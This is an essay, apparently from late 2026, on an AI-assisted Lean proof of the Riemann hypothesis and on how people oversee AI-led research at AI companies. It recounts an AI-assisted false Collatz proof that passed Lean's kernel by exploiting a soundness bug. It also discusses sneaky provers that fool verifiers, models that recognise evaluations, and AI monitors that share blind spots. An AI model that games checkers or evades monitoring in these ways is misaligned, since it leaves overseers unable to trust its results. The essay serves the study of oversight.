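Lean lets an author declare any statement to be an axiom, so anyone can "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line by assuming it. To guard against this, Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For Alpöge's theorems, it lists only the three that mathlib uses throughout:

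- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal;
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick a member from any collection that is not empty;
- `Quot.sound`: one can treat related objects as the same, as school arithmetic does with 1/2 and 2/4.

Together with Lean's built-in rules, these are somewhat stronger than ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Marcello Mamino (2026) prove that Lean can derive exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers as ZFC can with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sets of enormous size. A cautious reader might not want a theorem about primes to depend on the existence of such sets.

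A reader who believes that Lean's axioms do not lead to a contradiction can accept a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis without believing in the enormous infinite sets those axioms assume. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias showed that the hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about positive whole numbers. If H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the claim is that the divisors of n never add up to more than H + e^H log H. For n = 12 they add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.3. If the hypothesis were false, the divisors of some number would exceed this limit, and a long enough calculation in Lean would prove that they did. Lean's axioms would then prove both the hypothesis and its opposite, which is a contradiction.

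### When the kernel is wrong

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean's kernel accepted. The proof was invalid because the code exploited a fault in the kernel.

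In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains what went wrong. Lean users can define new kinds of objects, such as trees whose branches are lists of smaller trees. The kernel translates these complicated definitions into simpler ones. If a definition had a parameter that its contents never used, the translation dropped it, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead to a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced such a proof to a few lines and reported it, and Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later.

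Ordinary Lean code could not reach the fault, because another part of Lean catches such expressions first. Kumar's code got around this by sending the definition directly to the kernel. The false disproof had also passed nanoda, the independent checker. Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version Kumar used had a separate mistake that let the invalid expression through. Nanoda's developers had already corrected this mistake. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

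De Moura concludes that independent checkers still help, since the false proof needed two unrelated mistakes. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is less convinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when your own car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. De Moura's report contains a partial answer. After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI to look for further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. But Selsam had gone looking for these mistakes, and nobody had used them to pass off a false theorem.

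A second checker protects better against accidental errors than against deliberate attempts to get a false proof accepted. If two programs each miss one accidental error in a thousand, independently of each other, both will miss only one in a million. Programs that share code are not independent, however. The checker lean4lean had copied the kernel's treatment of these definitions and had the same fault. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can also search for a weakness in each program, as the Collatz proof illustrates. It is reasonable to worry that an AI whose task is to get a proof past Lean might do this, although Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean's bugs unless somebody asked it to.

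Joachim Breitner responded by having Claude write a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche was ready just in time for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) lists what one still has to assume. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so one has to trust that kernel, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The software that compiles con-leche could also contain mistakes, so Breitner made a second version, con-ron, in another programming language.

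This is slightly circular, since people trust con-leche because of a proof that the official kernel accepted, and Claude wrote both con-leche and the theorem it checked. Still, for the Riemann proof to be wrong, the kernel, nanoda and con-leche would all have to fail on the same code, and then fail again on Sernau's much shorter version. That leaves very little room for doubt compared with the review of the Kepler conjecture, where the human referees stopped at 99% certainty.

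### Who knows that the hypothesis is true

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not all on the same grounds. Someone like Rubinstein, who has read the statement and run the checkers, relies on the machines, the people who wrote the software, and the experts who have looked closely at mathlib's definitions. Most other mathematicians rely on what he and the Lean community report, much as most people know the four colour theorem by testimony.

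Alpöge's position is stranger, because authors have usually worked through their proof and know their theorem better than anyone else. He followed many of the ideas, but he says he has little mastery of some of the theory that Claude used. Finding the proof first gives him a claim to credit, but his confidence in the whole proof rests on the same checks as Rubinstein's.

It is simpler to say that mathematicians already know the Riemann hypothesis but don't yet understand it than to say that nobody knows it yet. One could object that a community knows a theorem only if its members have, between them, followed the reasoning. By that standard, group theorists know the classification, but nobody yet knows the Riemann hypothesis. This position is consistent but has an odd consequence. If a team finished reading Sernau's 76,000 lines next year and found no mistakes, mathematicians would then start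 to know something they had been using for a year, although their confidence would barely have changed.

Knowing that the hypothesis is true is useful by itself. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number n is prime, which tries small numbers in search of one that shows n is composite. Eric Bach later showed that trying the numbers up to 2(log n)² is enough if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. For a number with 100 digits, this means about 106,000 trials. Nobody could be sure that the test was always right until November 2026, but now anyone can be, without knowing how the proof works. Many other theorems that began with "assume the Riemann hypothesis" no longer need the assumption.

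### What people understand so far

The day after the release, Romero wrote that we know the hypothesis is true but not how or why. That was nearly right, and experts have made some progress since. Working with Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a guide, posting a 164-page version on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day. The guide deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over prime powers, and two estimates that it proves using published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 further statements but proves none of them outright. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

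This guide shows how the last part of the proof works and what the rest must establish. Number theorists have every detail of the proof but are still looking for its overall plan, unlike group theorists, who began the classification of finite simple groups with a plan and then spent years working out the details.

One way to measure their progress is to use a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described in 1936. It resembles the zeta function and has the same kind of symmetry, but some of its zeros are off the line. Any correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore fail for this function, and someone who understands the proof should be able to say where. Rubinstein's guide provides a hint. The main inequality is about prime powers, and the Davenport–Heilbronn function, unlike ζ, is not a product with one factor for each prime. But this is only a hint until somebody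 can explain why the inequality holds for ζ.

Lean does not check explanations of this kind. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. The theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still be wrong. They report that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the proof in its paper. For the Riemann hypothesis, people and AI systems are now translating in the opposite direction, from Lean into prose. A mistake in Rubinstein's guide would not cast doubt on the theorem, but it could mislead a student about why the theorem is true, and no program would detect it.

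Peter Woit of Columbia University complains that recent releases are mostly "vast amounts of lean code unreadable to humans". In *The Singularity* (December 8, 2026), he writes that nearly everyone has to wait for the people with the best AI agents to extract what they can from this code. His complaint fits the Riemann proof, whose first long guide needed three AI systems, but it doesn't fit every recent result. One of his readers studied the AI proof of VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about which polynomials a computer can evaluate quickly. He found the proof surprisingly beautiful and published his own explanation less than a week after its release.

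Woit was also responding to an announcement from the night before, in which Alpöge listed major problems in number theory that he said were solved. This time Alpöge posted no Lean files. The number theorist Yiannis Sakellaridis called this "unconscionable" and thought it better to wait before judging. He is right to wait, because other mathematicians have only Alpöge's word for these results, whereas in November they could rely on the checks. Alpöge wrote that the key had been to find the right definition, after which everything was ready. Such a definition could teach number theorists more than the list of theorems, but Woit could not find it in the announcement.

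## AI-led research in AI companies: what supervisors must understand

AI companies are handing more and more of their research to AI. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Number theorists can refuse to believe Alpöge's December announcement until he posts something that Lean can check, but no program can check most of an AI company's research, so it matters how much of it the supervisors understand.

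### How Anthropic measured Claude's share

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposes three things for the public to track: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic arrived at the figure for research:

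1. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents of July 2026.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories, from broad to narrow, with 378 at the narrowest level.
3. Claude investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model rated the work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works alone.

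At AL4, AI leads a task, which means that it does most of the task from a general instruction and people only supervise. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

A percentage like this depends on how one counts tasks. If choosing an experiment counts as one task and running twenty variations of it counts as twenty, an AI that runs all the variations leads 95% of the work without making the important decision. Grouping similar tasks into categories reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Claude was also rating its own contribution, and ratings by people or by another company's model would be more convincing. Still, a bias that stayed the same from February to August could hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26%.

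OpenAI now has an automated "research intern", according to its *Research acceleration* (2026). It carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Somebody also has to notice when the agents need help, because they often fail. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's November figure that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

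### Why supervisors might need to understand the work

The argument that people must understand AI-led research in order to supervise it runs as follows:

1. To accept a theorem with a formal proof, people need to understand only its statement, as long as they trust the checker.
2. Experimental research has no such checker.
3. Somebody therefore has to judge whether the question was the right one, whether the method could answer it, and what the result means.
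4. People have to take part in this judgement, because the research is often about whether AI can be trusted.
5. People learn to judge research by doing it.
6. AI is taking over the research they would learn from.

If all this is true, the people in charge of AI will become worse at supervising it as it does more.

### Work with and without a checker

People can accept the Riemann hypothesis without following the 17 million lines of its proof. The same is true of some software, including Joachim Breitner's proof checker con-leche. But a formal proof about a program needs an exact statement of what the program should do, and nobody has defined exactly what it means for a language model to be honest.

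Suppose an agent tests whether a new training method makes a model more honest. It asks the model the same 1,000 questions before and after training, and the score rises from 80% to 90%. If 500 of the questions had leaked into the training data, the model could have answered all of those correctly and still got 80% of the rest, which would produce the higher score with no improvement in honesty. The questions might also have tested general knowledge, where the model had no reason to lie, or the model might have learned to recognize when it was being tested. An experienced researcher would look for such problems, but someone who checked only that the code ran and the arithmetic was correct would miss them.

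However, some AI research has a fairly reliable score. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, a model has to make training code run as fast as possible. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025 and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast a year later. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. A supervisor doesn't need to understand every trick in the new code to time it and check that it still trains the same model.

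Companies also have an exact score, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that this score does not depend on the later stage, which teaches models to be honest and harmless, among other things (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). So experimental research does have some checkers, but the scores that are easiest to check leave out much of the behaviour that supervisors worry about.

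### Whether the judge has to be a person

AI is also improving at deciding what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken a poor detour. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step in 64% of them, compared with 51% for a model from six months earlier. Anthropic looked only at moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't mean that the model's judgement is better than theirs. A fair comparison would also include moments when the researcher had chosen well, and count how often the model would have suggested something worse. Anthropic still considers "research taste" (picking the right problems and spotting dead ends early) to be the main thing people do better than AI.

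Models may well come to judge research as well as people do. A company could then let AI judge research on faster code and lose little, since timing the code would reveal most failures. Research on whether models behave as intended is different, because the judge may have the fault that the research is meant to find. This is a good reason to keep people involved, even if they are worse judges on average. Kaplan argues that companies are too uncertain about alignment to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, without human oversight. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's fear that rare faults could build up from one model to the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them".

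### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

People might be able to learn from research they have not done themselves. Chess is a good test of this, because programs have beaten the best players for decades. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach some of AlphaZero's ideas to four grandmasters.

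AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for weighted combinations of these numbers that were higher along the line of play AlphaZero preferred than along lines it rejected. They favoured combinations that used few of the numbers, and called each combination a concept. They kept only concepts that contained something missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI by example. They chose positions where each concept mattered and used them as puzzles.

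The grandmasters solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a black pawn into advancing to h6, then retreated the bishop to e3. The grandmaster had moved it straight to e3. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained why the pawn's advance weakened Black's position. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

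All four players improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles per set, so the third player's gain amounts to two puzzles and the fourth's to one. Nobody attempted the second set without the lesson, so practice or easier positions could explain part of the improvement. But the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learned.

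The study gives some reason to think that experts can learn ideas from a machine that they did not discover themselves. It gives less reason to think that supervisors who are not experts can do the same. The players were among the best in the world, and they studied sequences of moves with no explanation in words. The researchers had also removed the concepts they could not teach to another AI, which may be the hardest ones for people to learn. Chess still has grandmasters, long after machines overtook them, because people like to play and watch one another, but a company has no such reason to pay researchers to do work themselves that a model does faster.

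### Training models to write checkable solutions

A model trained only to give correct answers may write solutions that are hard to follow. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tries to prevent this by training models through a game on school mathematics problems. A small model called the verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover earns them for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

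During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People who had to check solutions in limited time got better at judging the helpful prover's work, although the training had used only the small verifier, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work. A supervisor who doesn't know whether a model is being helpful or sneaky therefore can't treat clarity and persuasiveness as signs that a solution is correct.

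The game also requires somebody to know the right answers during training, because otherwise no one could tell which solutions to reward. Answer keys exist for school problems but not for open research questions.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues addressed the problem of AI-written solutions that are hard to follow. Two years later, First Proof's referees were still complaining about AI-written proofs for the same reason. Mathematicians can now leave correctness to Lean's kernel, whose result doesn't depend on how persuasive an explanation is. But supervisors of experimental research still depend on explanations, so the problem is as important for them as it was in 2024.

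### Whether supervisors are losing their skills

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work, so most were still checking what Claude did.

Some worried that they were losing the deeper skills needed to write and criticize code. One said it was getting "harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". A security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem. Some senior staff noticed that their junior colleagues asked fewer questions, so junior staff may also have fewer chances to gain that experience. Staff have since delegated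 far more. The Decoder quotes one employee who had not written any code for about five months.

This evidence is based on people's impressions, and others in the same survey said that Claude helped them to learn faster and to work in areas they would once have avoided. The survey did not measure whether anyone had become worse at finding mistakes. A company could measure this by planting flaws in code and experiments, asking staff to find them without AI, and repeating the test every year. If the people who delegated most to AI got worse fastest at finding them, the worry would be well founded.

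Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more, but somebody still has to judge the choices that a research agent makes. Few programmers can read machine code, but they can rely on compilers, which translate programs by fixed rules that people have tested over many years. Relying on agents is probably more dangerous for newcomers than for people who learned to do research before 2025. A senior researcher may get rusty, but a student whose problems all go to a model, as the Fields medallists fear, might never learn to tell a good experiment from a bad one. Group theory had a similar difficulty when few young mathematicians followed the generation that had proved the classification.

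### Letting AI check AI

One objection is that people don't need these skills if AI can check AI. Anthropic already relies on this for most of its monitoring. In August 2026 its agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic system blocked about 0.002% of them. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks. IT之家 reports that about 50 of these reach a person. People could not review all this work, so without AI monitoring, the realistic options are much less monitoring or far fewer agents.

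AI reviewers also find things that people miss. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and concluded that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them. All of these bugs had got past the checks in place at the time.

Adding AI reviewers helps less when they miss the same bugs. If each reviewer misses two thirds of the bugs and their errors are independent, three together will miss (2/3)³, or about 30%. But suppose that half of the bugs are of a kind that no model detects, and that each reviewer independently misses a third of the rest. One reviewer still misses two thirds overall, but three together miss 52%, and a thousand would miss 50%.

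The mathematician Najib Idrissi has the same concern about proofs (Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*). He asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, which often saves him time. But he does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. He then reads the argument critically himself. This is one mathematician's experience, and it does not measure how many errors models share.

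Human reviewers are useful because they are likely to make different mistakes from a model's, even though people also share errors with one another, as Kempe's early readers did. That advantage would shrink if people learned most of what they know about research from the models they supervise. A copy of the model under review is an especially poor reviewer when the fault could be in the model's aims, because the copy may have the same fault.

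### Testing outcomes without understanding

Supervisors could judge AI-led research by its results, whether or not they understood the work. Doctors judged aspirin this way. They prescribed it for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and they knew it worked because patients felt better.

This works well when the result appears soon and someone can recognize a failure, but badly when failures are rare. If a new model does something seriously wrong once in every 100,000 decisions, a test of 10,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A company whose agents make a billion decisions a month would have about 10,000 serious failures in that time. A researcher who understood the cause could test the situations that trigger the failure, and might need only a few dozen trials.

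Good tests are also becoming harder to make. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what METR's tests could measure. By November METR had harder tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Designing each new test and deciding what counts as success takes much of the judgement that testing was supposed to replace.

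### Trust and the need for auditors

Scientists have always relied on work they cannot check, as mathematicians do when they use the classification of finite simple groups. If people can trust colleagues, perhaps they can trust a model with a good record.

Idrissi accepts that they should, if reliable evidence shows that a system makes fewer mistakes than people on a particular kind of task. But he asks how we would know it was still reliable if we stopped checking, since a system may do worse after an update or on a new subject. He concludes that independent audits have to continue, both to find individual errors and to keep the evidence for trust up to date. He adds that a past reputation does not permanently exempt a system, or a person, from scrutiny.

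This makes human supervisors' work much more manageable, since an audit needs only a sample. If one project in twenty contains a serious flaw, an auditor who examines 60 projects at random has a 95% chance of examining at least one flawed project. But she also has to recognize the flaw. If she notices only one flaw in four, her chance of finding any falls to 53%. A company therefore needs enough people who could have done the research themselves, though not everyone has to understand everything its AI does. It also has to keep training their successors, even when the research no longer needs their labour.

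### What people outside the companies can see

On September 16, 2026, 42 mathematicians who are fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Green (2026) says in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that AI is developing at a very worrying speed. This is a reply to the many people who suspect that such warnings are hype from AI companies. Terence Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

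Mathematicians are unusually well placed to judge that speed, because they know how hard the problems were and can check the proofs without the companies' help. Their expertise is less useful for judging the chance of a catastrophe, which depends on how well people can control the models. However, they have seen how hard supervision can be even under favourable conditions. Results can be checked more reliably in mathematics than in any other field, yet mathematicians are still struggling to understand what AI has produced.

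People outside the companies can see much less of the research on AI itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR had better access than most when it studied Anthropic in October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so readers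 have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It could say so only because it had seen a private version of the company's report and other internal data.

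Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would stop at a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures, though he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies can calculate loss exactly, but a milestone for understanding is harder to define. It could require supervisors to find, say, nine out of ten flaws planted in AI-led projects. Outside evaluators would have to plant the flaws so that the company didn't set its own test. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, which should be enough to run such a test.
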